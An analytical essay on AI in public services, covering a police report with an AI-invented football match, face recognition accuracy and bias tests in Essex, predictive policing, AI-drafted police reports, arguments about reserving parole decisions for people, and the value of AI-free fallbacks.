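The committee was a safety advisory group, which advises on the safety of public events. It had to consider whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, later traced the force's advice in a letter to the Home Secretary. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) describes a process that was already going wrong before the invented match appeared.

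On 1 October, the force held a video call with Dutch police about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam a year earlier. Nobody recorded the call, and the officer who took notes threw them away after writing them up in an email. On 10 October, a commander sent the group's chair a letter containing false statements about the Amsterdam disorder. On 16 October, the group advised Aston Villa to give the visiting fans no tickets, which caused a public outcry. In response, the chair asked the police for a written report to support "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" on 24 October, and that report contained the invented match.

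The group therefore first advised the ban eight days before it received the report. The police watchdog's account, IOPC (2026), says the report "underpinned" the ban, but the report can have supported only the group's second review of the ban. The ban stayed in place for the match.

Anyone could have caught the error in a minute by looking up West Ham's past fixtures. The force also had an intelligence unit whose job included validating such material, but some of the report bypassed that unit. The officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in preparing the report. The most senior level of the force approved it. The chief constable told inspectors, and then a parliamentary committee, that the force hadn't used AI to prepare it. If he believed that, he had no reason to look for the kind of error AI makes.

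Cooke lists the match as the first of eight inaccuracies, and attributes only that one to AI. The report said 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed in Amsterdam, but Dutch commanders told the inspectors it was 1,200. It also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, when in fact one Maccabi fan had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs, influenced the force's advice. The invented match was arguably the least damaging of the eight errors, because the sentence about it did not mention violence.

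The force's acting chief constable switched off Copilot and said the force would use it again. That is a reasonable response to a fixable fault, but removing Copilot would have prevented only one of the eight errors. Sending the whole report through the intelligence unit could have caught most of them. In August 2026, the IOPC told the former chief constable, three officers and a member of staff that it was investigating their conduct. The IOPC alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

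### Two tests of the same cameras in Essex

Essex Police stopped using live face recognition for about eight months. It had begun regular use in August 2024, before anyone had independently tested its software for the force. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained that the force had justified its planned settings with a test of another company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

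In the first half of 2025, researchers from the University of Cambridge ran a field test for the force. Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that 188 actors walked past cameras on police vans on duty in Chelmsford. The National Physical Laboratory's test, described in the first section, used the same software at the same match threshold (the similarity score above which the system raises an alert), but its results were very different.

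| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Police vans in Chelmsford, 2025 | Video from London streets, July 2022 |
| People on the watchlist recognised | 50.7% | 89% |
| Correct recognition by ethnic group | Significantly higher for Black people | 94% for Black men, 86% for white men; not statistically significant |
| Test subjects wrongly matched | 6, of whom 4 were Black | 3, of whom 2 were Black, using a watchlist of 180,000 |

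The software therefore missed either 49% or 11% of wanted people. The weather and the street can explain part of the gap, but in the National Physical Laboratory's test the detection rate varied only between 84% and 93% across places and dates. The force's ethics advisers recommended bringing both teams together to find out why their results differed (ecda, *Data Ethics Committee minutes*, 2025). Without an explanation, Essex should rely more on the lower detection rate, because it comes from the force's own vans.

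The statistically significant finding of bias concerned correct identifications. If 100 Black men and 100 white men on the watchlist passed the cameras, and the laboratory's rates held, the system would recognise 94 of the Black men and 86 of the white men. This is unfair because a wanted white man has a better chance of escaping, but it doesn't make an innocent Black passer-by more likely to be stopped. Many people misunderstood this. Wilding and Booth's article begins by saying that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people, which sounds as though they wrongly flagged more innocent Black people.

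There is weaker evidence of that second kind of bias too. Four of the six people wrongly matched in the Cambridge study were Black, though only a quarter of the actors were. If errors were random, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation, but six cases are too few to measure the size of any effect. Essex Police nevertheless says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. The laboratory's result doesn't rule out this bias, since a difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real.

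Lowering the threshold to correct one bias can worsen the other. The Cambridge researchers suggested a threshold below 55 so that the system would recognise more people from the groups it tends to miss. But the laboratory found that at 50, false alerts differed significantly between groups. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the worst-affected group had more than one false alert per 1,000 faces. The police's chief scientific adviser considered 51 as a compromise. That setting would identify another 1.7% of wanted people but raise false alerts by 0.23%. If both figures are percentage points, a crowd of 100,000 with 10 wanted people would produce 230 more false alerts, and the system would find one more wanted person for about every six such crowds.

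The force kept the threshold at 55 and started using the software again in April 2026. By then, the supplier had adjusted the software and made it reject poor photographs, which the force had blamed for earlier false alerts. If those changes came after both tests, neither test measured the version now in use.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures for the first 22 deployments after the pause. The cameras scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, and officers approached 143 people and arrested 57. The supplier counts no false alerts, although about six would be expected at the laboratory's rate for a list of 1,800 photographs. The software may have improved, but officers didn't approach anyone after the other 30 alerts, so the claim that those were correct may rest only on an operator comparing two pictures.

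Some of Essex Police's own figures are wrong. Its deployment page puts the chance of a false alert at less than 0.2%, or one in 57,000, but one in 57,000 is about 0.002%. The page reports four false alerts among 108,000 faces in 76 deployments, or about 1,400 faces per deployment. After the pause, the average was about 16,000, and Big Brother Watch says the force had scanned 2.5 million people by the time the pause became public. Four false alerts among 2.5 million faces would be a far better result than the published one. Without an accurate count of the faces it scans, the force will struggle to notice when its error rate changes.

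### What the same officers could have done without cameras

The British Transport Police trial mentioned in the first section scanned more than half a million faces and produced one alert, which was false. According to Computer Weekly's *British Transport Police start using live facial recognition*, the trial began at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026 and was to last six months. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reports that by June the cameras had scanned 330,000 people without a correct match.

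The railway trial had an excellent error rate, with one false alert in half a million faces, but it found nobody. At Essex's rate after its pause, that many faces would have produced about 245 correct alerts. The railway watchlist may have contained few people who use those stations, or the cameras may have missed the ones who did. To tell which, the force would have had to send volunteers from the watchlist past the cameras, as Cambridge did. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the Metropolitan Police also had one false alert among almost half a million people in a pilot in Croydon. Officers there made arrests, so that pilot was much more useful even though it had the same number of false alerts.

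Wilding and Booth cite a Home Office statement that live face recognition led to more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, or about 62 a month. Those arrested included people wanted for rape, domestic abuse and burglary. Some had avoided the police for a long time, and a camera can find people who are no longer at any address the police know. Forces elsewhere are also using the technology more. Jacques (2025) reports in *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* that 463 of the 613 deployments in England and Wales since 2015 took place in 2024 and 2025.

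The figure doesn't show how many of the 1,300 the police would have caught anyway. Essex compares its cameras with an officer standing in a busy street with photographs of 1,000 wanted people. Almost anyone would do badly at that, so the comparison makes the cameras look good. Police conventionally look for a suspect by visiting his home, asking relatives, tracing a phone or waiting until a patrol stops him for something else.

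A fairer comparison would count officers' hours. If a camera deployment takes eight officers six hours, it uses 48 officer-hours, or about 18.5 per arrest at Essex's average of 2.6 arrests per deployment. If two officers visiting addresses made one arrest in an eight-hour shift, that arrest would take 16 officer-hours, and the cameras would be slightly less efficient. If they needed two shifts, it would take 32, and the cameras would be much more efficient. These staffing figures are invented, but a force could get real ones in a few months by randomly dividing its list of wanted people between the two methods. Essex could also compare the cameras with its eight months without them. Citing the force's data, its supplier says that officers could not have made the same 143 interventions by the old approach, but an arrest rate from those eight months would be more convincing.

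The effect on crime is even less certain. According to Big Brother Watch, which opposes the technology, a Cambridge study found no noticeable effect during or after deployments. Computer Weekly reports that evaluators from Cardiff University couldn't quantify any effect on crime prevention in the South Wales trials. The lack of a measured effect is a poor argument against cameras meant to find particular people, since arresting three wanted people in an afternoon may be worthwhile even if the number of street thefts doesn't change. It matters more if a force justifies the cameras as a deterrent.

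### When a face match becomes evidence

The comparison with conventional methods is stronger for stored images. In a retrospective search, software compares a face in an image from a crime scene, such as a security camera still, with a database of custody photographs. Without it, officers circulate the picture and hope somebody recognises the person. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales study in which identification took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. It also describes a man who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. The police arrested him within 48 hours because the software identified him from camera footage.

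The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, reported on 11 November 2026 that some officers don't check whether a name they get from retrospective facial recognition (RFR) is right, even though getting it in minutes leaves them plenty of time to do so. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* article, quotes the inspectors as saying that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some investigators made too few further enquiries, and in a small number of cases reliance on a match led to inappropriate action. Others searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces.

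Police run so many facial recognition searches that even a small proportion of careless ones matters. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a post by a seller of face-comparison software, gives the inspectorate's count as 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026. About 74% of them, or roughly 216,000, returned at least one possible match. Some of these searches may not have found the right person, because a search can return several faces and the right person may not be in the database. The inspectors also found that forces didn't always record their searches, so suspects and supervisors can't be sure of finding out how an investigation began.

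If an officer shows a witness the matched photograph, the witness may well agree even when the match is wrong, because the software selects people who look like the suspect. Officers therefore need to check the match against evidence other than the face, such as a phone's location, fingerprints or proof that the person was elsewhere. Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited, after the software confused him with another man of South Asian heritage. Police might have cleared him before the arrest by asking where he had been that day and checking his answer.

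The inspectorate had examined these searches at the government's request, for reasons set out in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. A laboratory test published in December 2025 had found that the software behind the national police database wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often. Many readers mistakenly thought the Essex study had established this kind of bias.

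Police forces kept the national system but withdrew a safeguard. The *Guardian* reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the change a month later because forces were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. How much this hurt investigations depends on how many of the missing matches were correct. If most were wrong, the higher threshold had saved officers work and kept police from visiting innocent people.

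Police leaders welcomed the inspectors' recognition of facial recognition's promise and said they remained committed to using it responsibly. The inspectors want clearer law because no comprehensive statute governs its use. A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

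### Predicting crime in Los Angeles and Chicago

Police use face recognition to look for people they already want, and predictive policing to try to forecast where a crime will happen or who will be involved. Two large American cities have given up prominent versions of predictive policing.

Los Angeles used PredPol, which learned from the times, places and types of past crimes and marked small areas for officers to patrol. Unusually, researchers compared it directly with the conventional method, forecasts by police analysts. *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler et al., 2015) found that the model correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent. In Los Angeles, patrols that followed the model's forecasts were associated with 7.4% less crime, while those that followed the analysts' had no significant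 effect. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, so an independent replication would have been valuable.

Results elsewhere were much worse. In 2023, the news site The Markup checked 23,631 of the software's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched a reported crime of the predicted type. This low rate isn't conclusive by itself, because a burglary in one small area during one shift is rare and a patrol may prevent it. A more useful test would compare the software with analysts making the same number of predictions, which The Markup's count doesn't do.

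Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Critics had long argued that the software sent officers back to the neighbourhoods they already patrolled most, where they would record more crime and so reinforce its predictions. The city's police inspector general had been unable to establish whether it reduced crime. But the chief of police said the reason was cost, as the pandemic had cut the budget. On that reasoning, the department could start using the software again once it had the money, even if nobody had settled whether it worked.

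Chicago's police scored people instead of places, using a Strategic Subject List meant to identify those most likely to be involved in a shooting so that officers could warn them or offer help. *Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot with 426 people on the list. Relative to a comparison group, being on the list did not change people's chance of becoming victims of a shooting, but it raised their chance of being arrested for one. Officers had little guidance on what to do with the names.

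Only three of the 405 people killed in the city over the following year were among the 426 on the list. Chicago has about 2.7 million inhabitants, so a listed person was still nearly 50 times as likely to be killed as an average resident, but the other 423 people on the list weren't killed. Whether the list is useful depends on how it is used. Offering those 423 people a job or a place to stay does little harm, but giving them extra police attention might do more.

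Later versions scored almost 400,000 people, partly using arrests that had not led to a conviction. Chicago ended the programme in November 2019. The police could rarely tell whether a warning had prevented a shooting or had been unnecessary, a problem shared by scores used to detain defendants. Even with a more accurate model, they would have had no effective response to a high score.

### Reports that an officer signs but didn't write

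Some prosecutors have refused AI-written text before it could enter a case. In 2024, the body-camera maker Axon launched Draft One, which drafts police reports from camera audio. That September, the prosecutor's office for King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that for now it would not accept reports written with AI.

The prosecutors' office feared that officers would overlook errors and then certify them under penalty of perjury. It had seen one otherwise good report that mentioned an officer who hadn't been at the scene. A defence lawyer who found such a mistake could use it to attack the certifying officer's honesty in that case and later ones. Prosecutors also objected that Draft One didn't save the first draft of a report, so nobody could tell afterwards which words were the officer's and which were the software's.

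Axon replied that officers remain responsible for their reports and must review and approve each draft. The software also leaves gaps for them to fill in. These safeguards help only with errors that the officer notices. Like a radiologist who sees the AI's reading first, an officer may adopt the draft's version of events. She should therefore write a short account of her own before opening the draft.

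When the AI's draft is deleted, a police department cannot compare it with the report the officer signed, so it cannot measure how many errors officers catch. Axon did not store drafts because doing so would create more material for police and prosecutors to disclose to the defence. But from January 2026, California law requires police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft for as long as the report.

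The time savings meant to justify these risks may also be small. A randomised trial in Manchester, New Hampshire, found in 2024 that AI drafting didn't make officers significantly faster at writing reports. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, gave up Draft One after a three-month pilot because it hadn't made them significantly faster either. Officers had to correct the draft and add whatever they had seen but not said aloud, because the software worked only from audio.

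## Should some decisions stay with people even if AI is more accurate?

The King County prosecutors refused AI-written police reports because they expected officers to overlook the software's mistakes. That objection would disappear if the software never made mistakes. Some philosophers and lawyers think that certain decisions should stay with people even then.

A parole board is a hard case for this view. It decides which prisoners may leave prison early, mainly by judging whether they would commit another crime. Suppose it hears 1,000 cases a year, and 400 of the prisoners would commit a serious crime if released. An AI system makes half as many errors of each kind:

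| Error | Board | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping someone in prison who would not have committed a serious crime | 120 | 60 |
| Releasing someone who then commits a serious crime | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

To set aside other arguments about error, assume that a careful trial established these figures, that the AI is more accurate for every ethnic group, and that it is no more likely than the board to get many cases wrong in the same way. Keeping the board then means that each year 60 more harmless people stay in prison and 40 more released prisoners commit serious crimes. Anyone defending the board has to identify a benefit that justifies this harm and that people can't get with less harm.

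A preference for human decisions isn't enough by itself to justify leaving a decision to people. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes in 2018 because residents objected to it. The city went back to human decisions, which Huq says found far fewer of the bad pipes. Decisions about prisoners differ from decisions about pipes because the state may owe a prisoner an explanation.

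### Someone to answer for the decision

The accountability argument runs as follows:

1. When the state keeps someone in prison, somebody must be able to answer for the decision and face a sanction for making it badly.
2. An AI system can't answer for anything, and a sanction means nothing to it.
3. So a person must make the decision.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because an institution can be held responsible for what a machine does. A railway company is liable when its signals fail, even though a signal can't be punished. Likewise, the state could compensate people harmed by a faulty parole system and dismiss an official who bought it without testing it.

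The parole board also does badly by this standard. American courts generally protect board members from being sued for damages over their decisions. A prisoner whom the board wrongly refused can't prove the error, and neither can a wrongly detained defendant. Whether a board or an AI decides, a sanction usually has to depend on how carefully someone made the decision or ran the system.

The philosopher John Tasioulas accepts that people remain responsible for choosing and designing an AI, but thinks this falls short of the responsibility a human judge takes. A judge commits herself to a particular decision and can defend it to the person it affects. The official who introduced the AI answers to everyone affected as a group, often for decisions she couldn't have foreseen. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, also cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who would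 herself prefer an algorithm but reports that the offenders she worked with preferred a human judge, even one who might make more errors.

This difference is real, but a human signature doesn't guarantee the personal responsibility that Tasioulas values. Under a plan in Nevada, an AI drafts rulings on unemployment benefits and a human referee signs those she agrees with. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim is to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee answers for each ruling, but she can hardly get to know the case in five minutes.

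The accountability argument therefore supports putting a named official in charge of the parole system, with the power to suspend it and a duty to defend its results, but it doesn't justify accepting 100 more errors a year.

### Reasons that a prisoner can dispute

A second argument rests on the state's duty to give reasons to anyone whose liberty or benefits it takes away. The person needs those reasons to understand and contest the decision. They must be the reasons that actually led to the decision, since there is little point in disputing reasons that played no part in it. On this argument, if an AI can't provide such reasons, a person has to decide.

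Tasioulas describes four ways an AI can fail to explain its decision. The explanation may be secret, or unknown even to the developers. It may be too technical for the person affected, such as a prisoner, to follow. It may not justify the result, as when a program distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background of the pictures. Or another program may have written the explanation afterwards, so that the explanation played no part in the decision.

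People fail in some of these ways too. Tasioulas cites a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. The cases were assigned at random, so differences between the applicants can hardly explain so large a gap, though each judge could no doubt have given reasons. Huq adds that human minds are also hard to see into, and that the US Supreme Court can decline to hear an appeal without saying why. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh would judge an AI by whether its written opinions persuade legal experts, regardless of how it reached its decisions.

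These objections weaken the case for the board, but the state still has a duty to give reasons. A prisoner needs to know what the system relied on because some of it may be false. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake emerged only when a conscientious official looked into it.

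Huq doubts that letting people appeal to a person who can overrule the AI would reduce errors overall, even though cases like Taylor's seem to call for it. People with weak cases would appeal too, and reviewers would believe some of them. He cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate when they overrode a risk score.

In the parole case, a reviewer reduces the total number of errors only if she is more than six times as likely to release a prisoner whom the AI wrongly refused as one whom it rightly refused. The AI refuses 420 prisoners, of whom 360 would commit a serious crime and 60 would not. If all 420 appeal, and the reviewer releases half of the 60 and a tenth of the 360, she corrects 30 errors and makes 36 new ones.

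A narrower appeal avoids much of this problem. Suppose a prisoner's file says he started a fight, and he can show that he was in the infirmary that day. An official corrects the file and reruns the AI, without making her own guess about his character. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. Such a right would have helped Taylor without requiring a person to decide every case.

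Some relevant facts are not among the model's inputs. For example, a prisoner with a long record of violence may have had a stroke that left him unable to walk. Huq's answer is to improve the model, but that won't help a prisoner whose case comes up this month. The official should be able to act on such a fact if she records it. She should also expect to find few such facts, since the probation officers' results suggest that people see exceptions where there are none.

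The duty to give reasons also favours models that people can read, like the three if-then rules for predicting arrests described earlier. If the opaque AI made 100 errors a year and a readable formula made 110, using the formula would add only ten errors a year and give every prisoner reasons he could check. The board makes 100 more errors than the AI, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones. The duty to give reasons is therefore a stronger argument for choosing readable software over opaque software than for choosing people over software.

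### Being judged by a person

The argument from respect is the hardest to answer with better software:

1. Whoever holds power over another person's life owes that person recognition as a fellow human being.
2. Recognition requires a decision-maker who understands what the decision will mean for this person and takes responsibility for it.
3. An AI system can do neither.
4. So the state wrongs a prisoner by leaving the decision to an AI, even when the AI is right.

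In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Christine Susienka defends a version of this argument for judges, doctors and others whose roles give them duties towards particular people. She holds that something is lost even if the AI always reaches the same conclusion as human experts. Some people feel this loss. Participants in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), a study of how people see automated decisions, found such decisions impersonal and complained that they left no room for negotiation.

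Huq replies that a human decision can be humiliating too. A prisoner may have ten minutes in front of a powerful stranger who goes through his failings and then ranks him. Some people would prefer a machine, and automated decisions that seem cold to people now may seem normal to their children.

A more basic objection is that taking a person seriously includes trying to get the decision right. A doctor who rejects a more reliable test because she prefers to examine the patient herself isn't showing him respect. The 60 additional harmless prisoners get a human hearing but stay in prison, although the AI would have released them.

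Susienka's argument doesn't directly address this objection, because it compares a person with an AI that decides equally well. She claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and wants public debate to settle which ones. Tasioulas also leaves open how far greater accuracy could outweigh the value of a human judge. Neither of them claims that keeping the board is worth 100 more errors a year, and their positions don't require that claim.

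Giving each prisoner the right to choose between the board and the AI would not settle what the state owes to victims of crime. If most prisoners chose the board, as Dhami's offenders might, they would have accepted the higher risk of wrongly staying in prison, but the victims of the 40 additional crimes would have had no say.

Susienka also objects that an AI judges a person by what similar people did, when he deserves a judgment about his own case. But a parole board does much the same when it draws on its experience of earlier prisoners, because there is no other way to predict what someone will do. Huq thinks the objection is stronger when the question is what someone already did. Suppose 90 of the 100 people in a shop stole something. Each is 90% likely to be a thief, but a court shouldn't convict anyone on that figure, because it would be the same even if he had stolen nothing. A witness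 who watched him would probably have given a different account if he were innocent. The demand for individual judgment is therefore much stronger in a criminal trial than in a parole decision.

### The part of parole that isn't prediction

Comparing error rates assumes that somebody has already decided how much risk is too much. An AI may estimate that a prisoner has a 20% chance of committing a serious crime, but no data can show whether that justifies another year in prison. That depends on how one weighs his liberty against the safety of others, and being good at prediction doesn't qualify a person or an AI to decide it.

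Even Huq thinks machines are unsuited to decisions with an ethical component. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) similarly argues that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but that decisions needing ethical judgment and attention to context require people. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, warn against inferring from people's flaws that machines would do better, because decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. In the parole case, their warning applies to deciding how much risk is acceptable, but much less to estimating the risk, which the trial has shown the AI does better.

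Predicting whether a prisoner is dangerous also doesn't settle whether to show him mercy. A board might let a dying prisoner go home even though he may still be dangerous. Huq points out that nobody has a right to mercy, so mercy can't support a right to a human decision. But a state can still want its officials to be able to show mercy, even if it doesn't owe mercy to anyone.

Lawmakers could therefore set the acceptable risk in public, while the AI estimates each prisoner's risk. An official would then meet the prisoner, explain the result, correct false entries and consider the rare reasons for an exception. The prisoner would still have someone to argue with, and the process would keep most of the AI's advantage as long as exceptions stay rare. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that such a right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and that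 the law should find other ways to support human agency. The official's role is one such way.

Susienka also worries that officials who only pass on scores may stop asking whether the rules are just, a question that people keep asking when they have to decide real cases. To guard against this, the board could keep deciding a random tenth of the cases in full. This would add about ten errors a year, far fewer than if the board decided every case.

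### What the law reserves for people

Lawmakers have restricted AI in several high-stakes tasks, for different reasons. We can distinguish these reasons by asking whether a rule would still be justified if the AI outperformed people.

| Rule | What it requires | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | No decision with serious effects on a person by software alone, with exceptions | What people are owed |
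| Article 5 of the EU AI Act, on predicting crime | No AI prediction that someone will offend based solely on a profile or personality traits | What people are owed |
| US policy on nuclear launch and a US–China statement, both from 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Control |
| Illinois law on therapy (2025) | No therapy by AI; licensed therapists may use it for support tasks | Accuracy, in the sense of competent care |
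| US federal rules on high-impact AI | Agencies must stop using systems that lack the minimum safeguards | Accuracy and control |

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Where the basis is consent or a contract, the person can still ask for human intervention, state her view and contest the decision, according to the copy of the text published by DATUREX, a German data protection firm.

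Lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, links Article 22 to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the "mere object of a machine decision". That reason applies however accurate the machine is. But the article's exceptions, such as allowing automated decisions when a contract requires them, suggest that lawmakers saw dignity as one value to weigh against others.

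The European Commission wants to move away from Article 22's general ban, according to AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026). An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop that change, as the digital rights network EDRi reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, and talks on the final law come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. Under the new British text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", so having a clerk approve every result without looking shouldn't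 be enough to avoid the rules.

The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from a profile has applied since February 2025. Its preamble cites the presumption of innocence, under which the state should judge people by what they have done. An accurate prediction would violate that principle as much as an inaccurate one. However, the ban applies only to AI, and a police officer who suspects someone because of that person's personality seems to violate the same principle.

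The nuclear rules are about keeping people in control, for the reasons given earlier. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American law passed the next month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's launch decision. The presidents' statement isn't a treaty, and neither country can verify that the other keeps to it.

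The stated purpose of the Illinois law is to ensure that people who seek therapy get it from qualified professionals. That would be a weaker reason for the law if trials showed that an AI treated depression better than therapists do. Supporters could then appeal to respect, since some patients want understanding from another person as well as relief from their symptoms. That would be a good reason to guarantee access to a human therapist, but a weaker reason to deny the AI to a patient who prefers it.

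The American federal rules don't reserve any task for people. They focus mostly on accuracy and control, requiring testing, monitoring and human oversight, although they also call for a way to appeal. An agency can keep using a system that meets the rules.

The parole AI would face other rules. The GDPR doesn't apply to criminal justice, but a parallel EU directive bans purely automated decisions there unless a law authorises them and guarantees the right to human intervention. Article 5 of the AI Act would forbid the system if it relied only on a prisoner's profile or personality, though probably not if it also used verified facts about his crimes and his conduct in prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. None of these rules exempts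 an AI for making half as many errors as the people it would replace.

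## What is an AI-free fallback worth, and what does it take to keep one?

An organisation that gives a task to an AI because the AI makes fewer errors still has to decide how to do the task when the AI isn't available. Like insurance, an AI-free fallback costs money every year and is useful only when something goes wrong.

Suppose the AI fails in one year out of ten. A failure costs 30 million euros if the organisation has no other way of working, and 5 million if it has one. The fallback saves 25 million once in ten years, so it is worth up to 2.5 million a year. More generally, its yearly value is

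f × s × (K₀ − K₁)

where f is the yearly chance of a failure, s is the chance that the fallback works when staff need it, and K₀ and K₁ are the costs of a failure without and with a working fallback. If the fallback works only 40% of the time, it is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × 25 million = 1 million a year. An organisation that spends 1.5 million a year on upkeep would gain 1 million from a dependable fallback and lose 500,000 on the one that works 40% of the time.

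A fallback lowers K, the cost of a shared failure in the rule from the second section. Suppose an organisation gains 790,000 euros a year from AI on ordinary cases, as the invented office did, and takes on this 10% yearly chance of failure. Without a fallback, failures cost it an average of 3 million euros a year, so it should not use the AI. A fallback that always works cuts that to 500,000, which leaves 290,000 a year to pay for upkeep. A fallback that works 40% of the time cuts it only to 2 million a year, or 20 million per failure, which is still more than the organisation gains from the AI, so it still should not use it.

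A dependable fallback is worth paying 1.5 million a year for if an organisation can no longer do without its AI. But an organisation that hasn't adopted the AI yet would do better to keep its old method, because the fallback would cost more than the AI would gain. It should therefore work out what a fallback would cost before buying the AI.

People also stop a system they suspect is faulty sooner if they have something to replace it with, a benefit the formula leaves out. Suppose a fault would do 3 million euros of harm a day, and stopping the system for a day costs 1 million without a fallback and 100,000 with one. To minimize expected cost, a manager without a fallback should stop the system once she thinks a fault is about 33% likely, while a manager with one should stop it at about 3%.

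### Four ways to lose an AI system

The chance that a fallback works depends on why the AI is missing.

| What happens | How long it may last | What else staff may lose | Would another supplier's AI help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage at the supplier or its cloud host | Hours or days | Other software on the same cloud | Yes, if it runs somewhere else |
| Cyberattack on the organisation | Weeks | Records, phones and email | Not until the network is back |
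| A fault that forces a shutdown | Days to months | Confidence in the AI's recent work | Only if it doesn't have the same fault |
| Loss of the supplier | Months or years | Often nothing, and there may be some warning | Yes, unless the reason applies to every supplier |

Outages are the most familiar reason to need a fallback. Sandle (2026), in *When banking AI meets cloud failure*, argues that accuracy is no longer enough as banks put AI deeper into their operations, because the AI must also stay under control when the infrastructure around it fails. Most outages are short, and for many tasks the best fallback is to wait, as with a letter to a patient that can arrive a day later.

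A fault is harder to deal with, because staff have to redo some of the AI's past work while doing the current work by hand. It is harder still if the staff have already gone, as at the eating-disorder charity that closed its helpline.

### Hospitals on paper

Cyberattacks on hospitals give the best evidence of how well fallbacks work, because they happen often and hospitals have to keep treating patients. On 8 November 2026, Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire detected a network fault that it later called a cyber incident. Two days later it had no phones or internet, could not accept incoming patients and had cancelled outpatient laboratory and X-ray appointments (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital faces second day of phone and internet outages*, 2026). The phones were back within about a week, but the hospital was still using its downtime procedures (McLaughlin, *Monadnock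 Community Hospital restores phone network; other systems stay down*, 2026).

The hospital had hoped to restore its services by 30 November, but it missed that date and stopped giving a new one (McLaughlin, *Monadnock Community Hospital continues fight to restore systems*, 2026). A neighbouring hospital, Cheshire Medical Center, asked ambulance crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere when that was safe (EMS1, *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another*, 2026). A hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, coped somewhat better with an attack in October. It kept its emergency room open and wrote on paper, though it had to send critical patients elsewhere (DysruptionHub, *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska*, 2026).

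Nobody has published a count of patients harmed in either case. Measuring such harm requires combining data from many attacks. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) does this by matching a database of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's computers and demand payment, to Medicare records. Its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), reports that the number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34% to 38%.

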